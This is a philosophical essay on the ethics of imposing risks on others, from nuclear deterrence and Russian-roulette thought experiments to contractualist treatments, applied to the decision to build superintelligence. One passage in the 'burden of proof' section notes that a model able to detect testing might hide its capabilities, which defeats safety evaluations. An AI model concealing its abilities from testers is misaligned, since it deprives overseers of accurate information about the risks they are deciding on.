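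Kavka concluded that deterrence was permissible on utilitarian grounds, while Lackey, in *Immoral Risks*, wrote that on those grounds it "stood condemned". The political philosopher Robert Goodin distrusted any attempt to weigh uncertain disasters against each other. Strategists had taught that no deterrent is perfect and that people must learn to live with uncertainty. Goodin (1995), in *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, replied that people shouldn't renounce certainties "even where they can reasonably be sought". Disarmament offers one such certainty, which doesn't depend on a probability estimate. Sinnott-Armstrong (1990), in *The Ethics of the Bomb*, noted that a two-sided nuclear war is impossible if one side has no nuclear weapons.

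Goodin's approach is attractive when the estimates are little better than guesses, as they are for superintelligence. Its weakness is that ruling out one disaster may make another more likely, and then it's hard to avoid asking how much more likely. Sinnott-Armstrong thought people should use whatever they knew about the probabilities, but he considered every principle for doing so controversial. He allowed that the problem might have no right answer.

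### Everyone else

Most of the people at risk from a nuclear war lived in neither superpower. McMahan thought such a war might kill most people in neutral countries, perhaps all. Even in a milder case, those countries would suffer deaths from fallout, more cancer and birth defects, and an economic and political collapse that would probably bring authoritarian governments to power. After he wrote the essay, scientists developed the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests around the world. He added a note saying nuclear winter made extinction much more likely than people had thought.

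Neutral countries also had less to gain from deterrence. McMahan argued that life in the Soviet bloc was generally no worse than in many other countries, some of them effectively under American domination. He asked whether his readers would rather be dissidents in communist Poland or in Iran under the Shah. The Americans were therefore risking many people's lives to protect freedoms those people didn't have. Nor did those people have a vote in Washington or Moscow. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* describes how countries without nuclear weapons have since drawn up a treaty banning them, on the grounds that they put all of humanity at risk. The treaty doesn't bind the countries that have the weapons, because none of them has joined it.

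The journalist Jonathan Schell made the most influential argument about extinction in his 1982 book *The Fate of the Earth*. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* counts the book among the popular manifestos for complete disarmament in the near future. Schell accepted that extinction was uncertain, but he argued that the stake was infinite in human terms and that any fraction of an infinite stake is still infinite, so nobody had the right to gamble with it. He thought all other risks fall within human life, whereas extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

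Taken literally, the mathematics leads to absurd conclusions. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that leads to global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. If any chance of extinction is infinitely bad, then crossing the street is as bad as starting a nuclear war. Disarmament would be infinitely bad too, since a disarmed country might later rearm in a panic. Schell's argument is better without the infinity, as a reason to treat extinction as far worse than even a very large number of deaths.

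McMahan thought that ideas implicit in Schell's book could explain why. If humanity could double the number of future people by settling a second planet, failing to do so would deny life to about as many people as extinction would. Yet almost nobody thinks it would be as bad. The difference is that extinction would also end human culture and take away much of the meaning of what living people do.

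A columnist for *The Times* of London argued in 1983 that if people thought the risks of deterrence worth taking for themselves, they needn't hesitate to take them for their descendants. The reasoning was that people who never exist lose nothing, whereas those born under a tyranny would suffer. McMahan answered that a Soviet victory, like the timing of a launch, would change who was born, so hardly any future person with a life worth living could complain that it had made them worse off. Someone who ignores future people when assessing extinction therefore can't count them when assessing how bad a long tyranny would be.

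### Setting fire to the sky

A small group of physicists had already had to consider risking everyone's lives. While building the atom bomb for the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, they worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance. Russell later said much the same about the Soviets. The physicists calculated that ignition was very unlikely, and the first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

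Emil Konopinski and two colleagues set out the calculations in a 1946 report. They found that burning air would always lose more energy through radiation than it gained from nuclear reactions, so the fire couldn't spread. But they concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself and also called for more research, but released it anyway. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists, because they wrote their report after the Trinity test, though they may have had the same doubts before it.

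In an often-repeated story from a 1959 magazine feature, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* contrasts that feature with the report's flat statement that a chain reaction in air is impossible. The physicist Hans Bethe, in a 1991 interview quoted by undefined314 on a physics forum, called ignition "incredibly impossible". In an online discussion, John Clark (2001) remembered the three-in-a-million figure but not where he had heard it.

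Compton may have said something like three in a million, but the number can't have come from the calculation, which showed that the fire would die out. At most it could have been a guess at the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. That chance would have been worth estimating, because weapons scientists did make mistakes. Clark mentions the Bravo hydrogen bomb test, which they expected to yield about 5 megatons but which yielded 15.

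A risk of three in a million would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths in 1945. Amodei's lowest figure for a civilisation-wide catastrophe from AI, 10%, is more than 30,000 times as high. Even if Buck invented the limit, the physicists had a calculation that gave good reason to think the danger was negligible. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so a company that adopted Compton's supposed limit today would have to stop developing it.

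### Where the comparison breaks down

Deterrence could at best keep people as safe and free as they already were, so its supporters had to justify the risk entirely by what it prevented. People who want to build superintelligence can also point to benefits it might provide, such as a cure for cancer, which is why Bostrom's argument about longer lives has no real Cold War equivalent. People in uninvolved countries might also gain a great deal from the AI gamble, if the benefits reach them.

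The nuclear danger came mainly from an enemy who might choose to attack. War could also start by accident, and McMahan called false alarms disturbingly frequent, but even then someone would have had to decide to launch. Hook could therefore argue that being ready to fight made a war less likely. Being ready to build a superintelligence doesn't make misalignment less likely, and this readiness gives rivals a reason to hurry.

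During the Cold War, one country could have ruled out a two-sided nuclear war by disarming, but one company or country can't rule out a misaligned superintelligence by stopping, because somebody else might build it and endanger everyone. This makes a unilateral pause less useful than unilateral disarmament might have been. But governments that fear misalignment should find a mutual agreement to pause easier to keep than a nuclear one, because a secret superintelligence, unlike a secret nuclear arsenal, might turn on its owners.

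## When is it wrong to expose someone else to a risk?

The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, so the neutral countries McMahan wrote about suffered no fallout or famine. If the superpowers still wronged those countries, they did so only by putting them at risk. Philosophers call this risk imposition, meaning an act that raises another person's chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. They mostly study it through smaller cases involving drivers, factories and people with revolvers.

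Suppose a man finds a stranger asleep, loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the stranger's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. Almost everyone thinks the man did something terrible, and that a witness would have been justified in using force to stop him. The obvious explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk, but a right against every risk would forbid nearly everything, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Driving to work puts pedestrians at risk, and flying endangers people in the houses below. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that even making toast has a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Yet if people have no right against being put at risk, it's hard to say how the man wronged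 the stranger.

A natural compromise is that people have a right only against high risks, but any threshold for a high risk faces counterexamples. Smith supposes a threshold of one in 500,000. If the man first picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, the stranger's chance of dying is one in 600,000. That is below the threshold, yet a witness would still be justified in using force to stop him.

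The other problem arises when a risk is spread over many people. If a landowner dumps a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river instead, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. Under a threshold between those two figures, dumping it in the pond would be a violation and dumping it in the river would not, even though dumping it in the river will probably harm somebody.

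### Adding up the harm

Someone can avoid the puzzle by rejecting the right and choosing the act with the best expected value, counting everyone affected. On this view, making toast is fine, and the river is a thousand times worse than the pond.

The best argument for judging risks by their expected harm is that it works in the long run. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) gives the example of a region where 400 people a year will die on the roads if seat belts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. With so many accidents, the results will stay close to the average, so the law will save about a hundred people a year. A single decision offers no such assurance. Suppose the choice is between a 0.1% chance of killing 50 people and a 10% chance of killing one. The first has fewer expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but nobody can know that it will turn out better. Choosing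 it can still make sense as part of a general policy covering many such decisions. Hansson adds that this reasoning doesn't extend to nuclear war, because no policy could cover enough decisions for the outcomes to average out.

Hansson's more serious objection is that adding everything together ignores who bears the risk. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and the only repairman who can fix the leak would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just afterwards. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, so maximizing expected value requires it. Hansson thinks a rational person could accept all these figures and still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

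The method also gives the wrong kind of reason against the roulette. With 100,000 revolvers, the stranger loses about 35 minutes of life expectancy, assuming he had 40 years left. By this method, the pleasure of the people watching would outweigh that loss if there were enough of them. A defender can rightly reply that such a practice would frighten people and encourage worse, but surely the reason it is wrong to shoot at a sleeping man isn't that too few people enjoy it. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating argues that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits, and bases this on autonomy rather than welfare. He notes that American safety rules often require more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would.

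### Nozick's boundary

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick starts from rights instead. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he describes them as a boundary around each person that others may cross with that person's consent. He then asks why a society should forbid people to cross it without consent if they pay full compensation, enough to leave the victim no worse off than before.

One reason is that people who cross boundaries don't always get caught, so theft, like cheating on a pause, can benefit the offender even if those who are caught must compensate their victims. Another is that full compensation lets whoever crosses the boundary keep all the profit, whereas in a voluntary deal the other person could have held out for a share.

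Nozick's most original reason is fear. If the law let anyone break a stranger's arm for a fair price, people would be afraid even though they knew they would be paid. Most of them would never have an arm broken, so nobody would owe them compensation, and no single attacker would be responsible for the general fear. He concludes that a society may prohibit acts that people would fear even with a guarantee of compensation. This reasoning applies to the roulette case even though the stranger was asleep and felt no fear, because people would be afraid if the law allowed such acts.

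Nozick didn't think a threshold could deal with smaller risks. Believers in natural rights hold that stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, so no harm is too small to count, and he saw no principled way for them to decide which probabilities are too small to count. For some of the hard cases, he proposed that when an activity is a normal and important part of life but one person is especially dangerous at it, others may forbid that person to do it if they compensate them for the disadvantage. His example is a driver with epilepsy. People who ban the driver for their own safety might owe the driver the cost of taxis, but they owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers.

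Nozick used similar reasoning to justify the state. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he argued that people who privately enforce their own rights create a risk of open conflict, and fear of it, so a dominant protection agency may stop them as long as it compensates them. Warren's *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that every step of this justification fails. The point about the driver could still hold even if Warren is right, since it doesn't depend on how states arise.

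A more relevant weakness is that Nozick relies on what is normal and important in people's lives. Smith doubts that custom can matter so much. Making toast would be just as innocent if hardly anyone owned a toaster. In Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", villagers cherish their tradition of drawing lots to decide whom to stone, but that doesn't make it any better.

### Can a right give way to a slice of toast?

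The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called a risk that never turns into harm a pure risk. Her essay "Imposing Risks" also considers an opposite case, in which she turns on her stove and by a freak accident kills her neighbour. Thomson held that turning on the stove was permissible, but that she ought not to have caused her neighbour's death. The standard objection is that both can't be true, because she caused the death by turning on the stove.

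Only the permission can guide her when she decides whether to turn the dial, if it depends on what she could have known and the prohibition depends on what really happens. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek criticises Thomson for this reason in *Imposing Risk*. According to a review in Jotwell, he judges risks by the evidence a reasonable person would have, and includes a duty to take reasonable care to check the facts before acting. So someone who doesn't know that their stove leaks gas has an excuse only if they have taken reasonable care to find out.

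Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, distinguished a right against all risks from a right against high risks. David McCarthy defends the right against all risks by allowing other considerations to override it. A sick woman who takes a stranger's medicine to save her own life infringes his property rights, but does nothing wrong. Similarly, a person making toast infringes the neighbours' rights by putting them at risk, but is permitted to do so. This view gives the right answer about the chemical, since the river involves a million infringements and the pond only one.

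But a right that someone's wish for toast can override is weak. McCarthy also needs to explain why the roulette is so much worse than making toast when the probability of harm is just as small. Following a suggestion of Thomson's, he says that the man with the revolver intends to impose a risk, while the person making toast merely foresees one. Smith has two good counterexamples. If the man's toaster is broken and someone offers him toast for playing roulette on a sleeping person, he wants only the toast, but pulling the trigger is hardly any better. And if a spiteful neighbour uses her toaster purely to endanger the man next door, her motive is nasty, but nobody could justify breaking her fingers to stop her.

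In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm thinks the problem of paralysis is probably fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain which risks are large enough to count. Allowing the right to be overridden doesn't solve the problem, because on the usual view every infringement creates a duty to compensate. Even someone making breakfast would then owe compensation to everyone on the street for exposing them to a tiny risk.

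Smith's own solution is to measure a risk by how much explanation the harm would need, as well as by how probable it is. If the toaster killed the neighbour, people would want to know about the wiring, the smoke alarm and why nobody put the fire out. If the revolver killed the sleeper, nobody would need an explanation beyond the fact that someone had pointed it and pulled the trigger, because the bullet had to be somewhere. On this measure, adding revolvers doesn't lower the risk. Spreading a risk among a million people doesn't lower it either, because if harm to somebody would need little explanation, so would harm to at least one particular person.

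This distinguishes toast from roulette better than any threshold does. But suppose a factory has a one-in-ten chance of exploding, and would explode only if three valves failed in an odd sequence. An explosion would need special explanation, yet the neighbours are entitled to complain. Smith suggests that people might have two rights, one against highly probable risks and another against harms that would need no special explanation. That seems sensible, though he admits he hasn't fully explained why the second right exists.

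### A fair system of risks

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to any risk, but that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

Driving is the clearest case. Drivers endanger one another, and in return nearly all of them can get around. Even people who don't drive benefit from ambulances and delivery vans. The stranger in the roulette case gets nothing in return for his risk, however small it is, so he keeps his right not to be exposed to it. Hansson's view also applies to a chemical factory whose profits enrich a country while its smoke falls on one town. Judged by expected value, the factory would be acceptable if its total profits were large enough, but on Hansson's view the town could object that the arrangement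 is unfair to its residents.

It's less clear what counts as a system. The factory's owner might say that it belongs to modern industry as a whole, which has made the townspeople far richer than their great-grandparents. By that definition, almost any factory passes. If the system is just this factory, the townspeople may well be worse off because of it. It's also unclear who has to benefit. A hermit living under a flight path may get nothing from aviation. If each person must gain, the hermit can block every flight that passes overhead, and the paralysis returns. If it's enough that most people gain, the hermit's right is overridden for other people's convenience.

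Hansson would probably answer that the hermit should get something in exchange, such as a quieter route or money. His criterion still seems to me the best short answer to the puzzle, because it requires whoever imposes a risk to identify something the exposed person gets from it. Drawing the boundaries of a system takes judgement, and people who profit from a risk will be tempted to draw them widely.

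### One death in a million

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, and they compare people's objections one at a time, so small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a terrible loss to one. This protects the repairman, but it leaves open whether his objection should depend on his chance of dying or on his death. Ex ante contractualists go by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, while ex post contractualists go by how people end up. Suikkanen explains that T. M. Scanlon's original version was ex post.

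Suppose a city of a million people can treat its water in a way that spares each resident one day of illness. The treatment also gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of dying, independently of everyone else. The average resident has 40 years left to live.

Ex ante, the treatment is well worth the risk for each person. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 40 years reduces life expectancy by about 21 minutes, and the treatment gives each person a day of health. Nobody has a reasonable objection to it beforehand, and anyone could object to a principle that forbade it.

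The deal looks very different ex post, because the chance that at least one person dies is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Whoever dies loses 40 years, and nobody else gains more than a day. If we compare people one at a time, the victim has by far the strongest objection, and it doesn't matter that a million days add up to more than 2,700 years. In a city of ten million, a death would be almost certain. The ex post objection therefore becomes harder to avoid as the city grows, although each resident faces the same deal.

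The table varies the example. It assumes that the ex post view treats one expected death as a real person's death.

| Version of the treatment | Expected value | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Allow | Allow | Forbid |
| It saves each person only ten minutes of illness | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| All the risk falls on 1,000 residents near the plant | Allow | Forbid | Forbid |
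| It will certainly kill one known person | Allow | Forbid | Forbid |
| It saves each person from a 1-in-100,000 chance of death | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The ex ante view and expected value give different answers when the risk falls on a few people. Each of the thousand residents near the plant, for example, would lose about 15 days of life expectancy to gain a single day. The ex post view can permit some deadly risks, as the last row shows. Without the treatment, about ten people would die, and each would have as strong an objection as the one person the treatment kills.

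*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante view with a case about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a permanent limp. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of dying. About a thousand children would die with the riskier vaccine, and death is far worse than a limp, so the ex post view favours the safer one. But a parent thinking only of their own child might well choose the riskier one, and if every parent would, it's hard to see whom the doctors wrong by giving it. An ex post rule might also prohibit air travel, because some passengers will die and the others gain only convenience.

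Frick has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't justify an experiment that kills a few children, chosen by lot, to save the rest, since this too would improve every child's prospects before the draw. He divides the plan into steps and asks whether each is justifiable when the time comes. Once the lot has picked a child, nobody can justify the experiment to her. This problem doesn't arise with the vaccine, because the doctors never know which children will die until it is too late to save them.

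This is ingenious, but its verdict depends heavily on the doctors' ignorance. If a genetic test could identify the thousand children for whom the vaccine wouldn't work, using the vaccine would become wrong on Frick's view, though no more children would die. Frick accepts that known victims have priority over unknown ones. Rüger argues that Frick's defence of this priority is unsound and that contractualists should adopt an improved ex post view instead. Suikkanen would combine the ex ante and ex post views by counting both the risks people face and the harms they suffer.

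In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer argues that ex ante reasoning also can't explain why the victims of useful but risky activities deserve compensation. If the water treatment was a fair deal for everyone beforehand, the family of the person who dies seems to have no complaint. Most people would say the city owes the family something, and on this point the ex post view looks better. The ex ante view also ignores how different people's risks are connected. A new treatment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing the whole city gives each resident the same chance of death as the original treatment. Someone who thinks the new treatment is worse because it might leave no city behind is relying on a reason that isn't about any one resident's prospects.

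Rahul Kumar, in "Risking and Wronging", focuses more on how people treat one another than on comparing outcomes. On his account, a drunk driver who speeds past a pedestrian without hitting her still wrongs her by risking her life. She was entitled to expect drivers to keep the danger within acceptable limits, and he behaved as though he owed her no justification. In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) argues that risky policies can also wrong people who aren't alive yet. That would let contractualists explain how a policy can wrong later generations even if it changes who is born. Kumar's account explains why near misses matter, but it needs a separate account of which limits are acceptable, and ex ante and ex post contractualists would set those limits differently.

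### Is anyone harmed when nothing happens?

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that being at risk is itself a harm. People prefer not to be at risk, and on this view exposing them to danger makes them worse off by frustrating that preference, even if they are never hurt or frightened. If so, the sleeping stranger was harmed, and nothing more is needed to explain the wrong.

The law of negligence requires compensation only when there is a loss, as Rowe notes in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*. If risk counted as a loss, everyone who lived near a leaking chemical plant might have a claim before anyone fell ill. Rowe rejects the idea that risk is itself a harm, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Once the cylinder stops spinning, the bullet either is or isn't in line with the barrel. The one-in-six chance then describes what the man knows, and it's odd to think his ignorance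 makes the stranger's life go worse. If a resident near the plant does get cancer, it also seems wrong to say she has suffered two harms, the cancer and the earlier chance of it. The view based on people's desires remains unpopular, though Zhou has recently defended it against objections in *Undesirably risky affairs*.

Oberdiek thinks that putting people at risk takes away safe options, much as laying traps in their way would. If a farmer hides a trap on one of two paths across a field, a walker who takes the other path isn't hurt, but she had only one safe path when she thought she had two. Oberdiek thinks this limits her autonomy, which requires a decent range of options. He adds that someone who puts another person at risk without good reason claims authority they don't have over that person's life. The argument about options fits a polluted river, which makes fishing and swimming dangerous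 for years. It explains the roulette less well than the argument about authority does, because the sleeper was not choosing anything at the time.

In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) extend the idea about authority by drawing on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. They call a risk dominating when people's safety depends on someone who can endanger them at will and get away with it. One of their examples is an office cleaner in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic whose employers didn't tell her that she might be exposed to the virus at work. She had a complaint even though she didn't catch it, because people with more power had decided what danger she would face and could do so again. Another example comes from Chandler, Arizona, where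 a self-driving taxi that Google was testing nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His mother said, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

Domination explains why a small risk from a powerful company can feel worse than a larger one from a neighbour, which the other accounts miss. One objection is that people playing frisbee in a park also put strangers at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this is a weak reason against playing and that the benefits easily outweigh it. The account also explains little about playing roulette on a sleeping dog or editing a healthy baby's genes, since dogs and babies don't have the kind of independence that domination threatens. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that risks may be wrong for different reasons in different cases. I think this is right, so a person can wrong someone by endangering them even if risk is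 never a harm in itself.

### Where the theories mostly agree

No theory here handles every case, but most support similar conditions for exposing other people to a serious risk. There should be a good reason for the risk and no safer way to achieve the same thing. Whoever imposes it should take proper precautions. The benefits and dangers should be shared fairly, victims should be compensated, and the people exposed should have some say. Someone who looks only at expected value will treat these conditions as useful rules that can be broken for a large enough total benefit, while supporters of the other theories think people are owed at least some of them.

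The roulette fails the necessity requirement because amusement isn't a good enough reason to endanger anyone's life. A necessary risk can also become unnecessary. If the city could prevent the same illness by fixing its old pipes, it would be wrong to keep using a treatment that sometimes kills. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) includes a similar requirement for sufficient reasons in a theory based on rights. Steigleder also counts the rights of those who impose risks, since forbidding every dangerous activity would leave people with little freedom to live their lives.

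Precaution is difficult because dangerous things can look safe for a long time. Hansson points out that studies of disease in human populations can reliably detect only increases of about 10% or more. Around one person in ten dies of a common condition such as heart disease, so a chemical that killed one more person in every hundred might go unnoticed. Yet people usually want to keep such risks below one in 100,000 or one in a million. A lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that something is safe enough, and regulators may need safety margins of a thousandfold or more. Hansson adds that experts make mistakes, so a precise figure from them shouldn't end the discussion, just as someone who has checked that a revolver is empty can still sensibly refuse to have it pointed at his head.

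Fair sharing doesn't require everyone to face exactly the same risk. A firefighter accepts more risk than an accountant does, and gets paid for it. The difficult cases arise when some people profit from a factory while others in the town breathe its smoke. Moving the factory or paying the town a share of the profits would help, but spreading the same smoke over more people might only make more people ill.

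Compensation works best when money can repair the damage and someone can trace its cause. Hansson imagines a company exposing a thousand people to a chemical that raises the number who get leukaemia from ten to fifteen. The chemical has caused five cases, but no doctor can say which five. The company could pay all fifteen patients, or pay everyone exposed before anyone falls ill, but it can't compensate anyone who has died. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm argues that it is wrong to impose risks of harm that nobody could realistically repair. Applied strictly to every possible death, this principle would rule out driving. It is more plausible for disasters so large that nobody would be left with the means to repair the harm.

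Compensation also doesn't change who has the power to impose the risk, which is why Maheshwari and Nyholm want the people exposed to take part in the decision, challenge it and hold someone responsible afterwards. This can't always mean a veto. Hansson notes that if everyone could block every risk, one person could stop the neighbours driving and they could stop that person heating a house with coal. But people can have some say without having a veto. The cleaner said later that she wouldn't have gone in if she had known about the virus. Her employers could have told her and let her refuse the shift without losing her job.

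## May anyone impose a risk of extinction on everyone?

In August 2025, when Sam Altman was about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5, Häggström compared him to a taxi driver deciding whether to risk jumping a drawbridge. The driver asks his passengers, you and your two closest relatives, and you decline. Häggström thinks three differences each give Altman a stronger duty than the driver to hold back. Nobody knew the probability that GPT-5 would cause a catastrophe, and much more was at stake, in benefits as well as lives. Altman had also asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering, whereas the driver asked his passengers.

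Altman's lack of permission clearly counts against him. The larger stakes are less decisive, since a bigger prize can justify a bigger risk. Häggström reaches his conclusion by adding that a rogue AI would do many orders of magnitude more harm than the product was meant to do good. That seems right for a new chatbot, but Bostrom denies it for a superintelligence that could cure ageing. Not knowing the probability isn't decisive either, because the true figure might be tiny, though it is a good reason to find out more before taking the risk. The fact that no catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 that month doesn't show the release was right, just as an empty chamber doesn't excuse the man with the revolver.

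### The burden of proof

Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He doesn't treat that calculation as final, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can justify almost anything. But he puts the current risk at 10% or more, which is too high for that objection to apply.

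He doubts that today's safety tests could ever meet this burden. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and people have often discovered new abilities in models many months after release. A model that can detect it is being tested might hide what it can do, so the results are reliable only if the model is already trustworthy. A company also has to run a model internally before anyone can test it, which may itself be dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported that two AI companies had paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, which suggests they take this last problem seriously.

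Asking developers for proof is not unusual. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a 2024 paper on AI systems that make risky choices for their users, argues that anyone who takes serious risks on other people's behalf owes them a duty of care, and that developers therefore have to test extensively before deployment. People who want to wait should have to justify themselves too, since, as Bostrom could object, waiting is also deadly. But the deaths from ageing and disease are already well documented, whereas developers hold most of the evidence about their new models, so it makes sense to ask them for it.

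Häggström doesn't say what would satisfy his standard, which is its weakness. He says no available testing method overcomes these problems, so for now his burden of proof in effect requires a halt. Even the physicists who studied whether an atom bomb could ignite the atmosphere might not have met it, since they found ignition very unlikely but still wanted further work.

### What makes extinction different

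After an ordinary accident, such as a factory explosion, the company responsible can compensate the injured and the families of the dead, and a court can force it to. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate or sue. A company could pay people in advance, as employers do when they pay more for dangerous work, but the money is worth little to someone who has no time to spend it and no surviving family to leave it to.

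People also can't avoid the risk. Someone who is afraid of flying can take the train, and someone who distrusts a factory can at least try to move away. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill people who had never used it, invested in it or voted for a government that allowed it.

People may accept risks for themselves that they may not impose on others. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) gives the example of an old hermit with no family who swims for pleasure although he might drown. Hardly anyone would say he does wrong. A terminally ill patient may likewise take an experimental drug with a 50% chance of killing her, but she may not put it in the city's water supply, even if it would cure everyone else who survived. Anyone who launches a superintelligence accepts the risk for everybody. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery therefore helps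 explain what a patient might sensibly choose, but it doesn't show that a surgeon may operate on eight billion people at once when some of them would refuse.

### When everyone expects to gain

People who want to build superintelligence can also find their best defence in the fact that everyone would die together, because nobody would be sacrificed for the rest. In the water treatment example, each resident had a one-in-a-million chance of dying, but there was a 63% chance that somebody would die so that the others could avoid a day of illness. If the risk of extinction is 10%, each person has a 10% chance of dying, and the chance that anybody dies this way is the same.

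Suppose launching raises every living person's life expectancy. Ex ante contractualists ask whether anyone could object given their own prospects beforehand, and it seems nobody could. Humanity's lost future isn't grounds for objection either, because contractualists count only personal reasons, as the research organisation Rethink Priorities explains. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante view has consequences most contractualists couldn't accept, and that they should judge risks ex post instead. But switching to the ex post view makes less difference here than in the city, because the chance that someone ends up with a complaint is no greater than each person's own chance of dying.

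The economist Marc Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, gives this defence a formal basis. He generally rejects the ex ante view because it ignores how unequally people may end up, but he makes an exception when each possible outcome would leave everyone equally well off. The population is then like one person taking a risk, and he thinks it should do whatever is best for each member in expectation. One objection is that society should avoid a widespread catastrophe whatever else it must give up. Fleurbaey suspects that this appeals to people because a catastrophe might endanger later generations, and he replies that his population already includes any later generations that matter. That reply works for a fixed population, but extinction would change who ever exists, so his exception supports the defence only if we leave future people out.

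Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) also make one of the best arguments against relying on everyone's expected gain, in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* Two boys will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. One medicine would leave both considerably impaired, with a quality of life of 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The other would give one boy perfect sight and leave the other severely impaired, at 0.65, with equal chances for each. The second medicine is better for both in expectation (0.825 against 0.8). But Teresa cares about whoever ends up worst off, so if she knew which boy would lose, she would choose the first medicine, whichever boy it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it even though she doesn't know.

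Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument doesn't apply to a launch that would either help everyone or kill everyone. Teresa would launch if she knew it would help everyone and wouldn't if she knew it would kill everyone, so without knowing the outcome, she can't infer what she would choose with full information. They say explicitly that their argument implies nothing about cases where everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated.

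They also argue that if Teresa could easily find out what a medicine would do and didn't bother, she couldn't justify the result to the boy who lost by saying that it had looked like a fair bet. Finding out whether a superintelligence is safe isn't easy, and people will die while researchers try. But a developer who could learn a lot from another year of work can't defend a launch merely by saying that everyone's prospects looked good on the evidence available.

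### Eight years left or seventy

The defence requires everyone to gain, but people have very different amounts to lose. Suppose each person knows how long they would live without superintelligence. If a successful launch adds 20 years, someone with L years left gains on average as long as the risk of extinction is below 20/(L + 20). The table gives this break-even risk for four people. It also gives the break-even risk if success adds 1,400 years for everyone, with and without a 3% yearly discount. The figures are illustrative and not Bostrom's, but they apply his reasoning to one person at a time.

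| Years left without superintelligence | Success adds 20 years | Success gives 1,400 years | 1,400 years, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 99% | 78% |
| 20 | 50% | 99% | 54% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% | 28% |
| 70 | 22% | 95% | 10% |

If people would live for 1,400 years and value distant years as much as near ones, everyone in the table would gain at any risk up to 95%. On the more modest assumptions, the defence fails at a much lower risk, because it holds only up to the break-even risk of the person with most to lose. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to the writer Cal Newport. If that were the risk of a launch, it would be about enough to give the person with 70 years left a complaint under the discounted figures.

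Above that point somebody loses, and contractualists have to compare complaints. Take a launch that would add 20 years to each person's life if it went well, but has a 30% risk of extinction. A person with 8 years left would gain 11.6 years on average, while a person with 70 left would lose 7. Measured in years, the older person's complaint against not launching is stronger than the younger person's complaint against launching, until the risk reaches about 34%. So a contractualist who counts only expected years might approve quite a dangerous launch for the sake of the old, even though the young would lose by it.

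Bostrom also argues that giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for haste. Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. The old, sick and poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and sick can't wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom says their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

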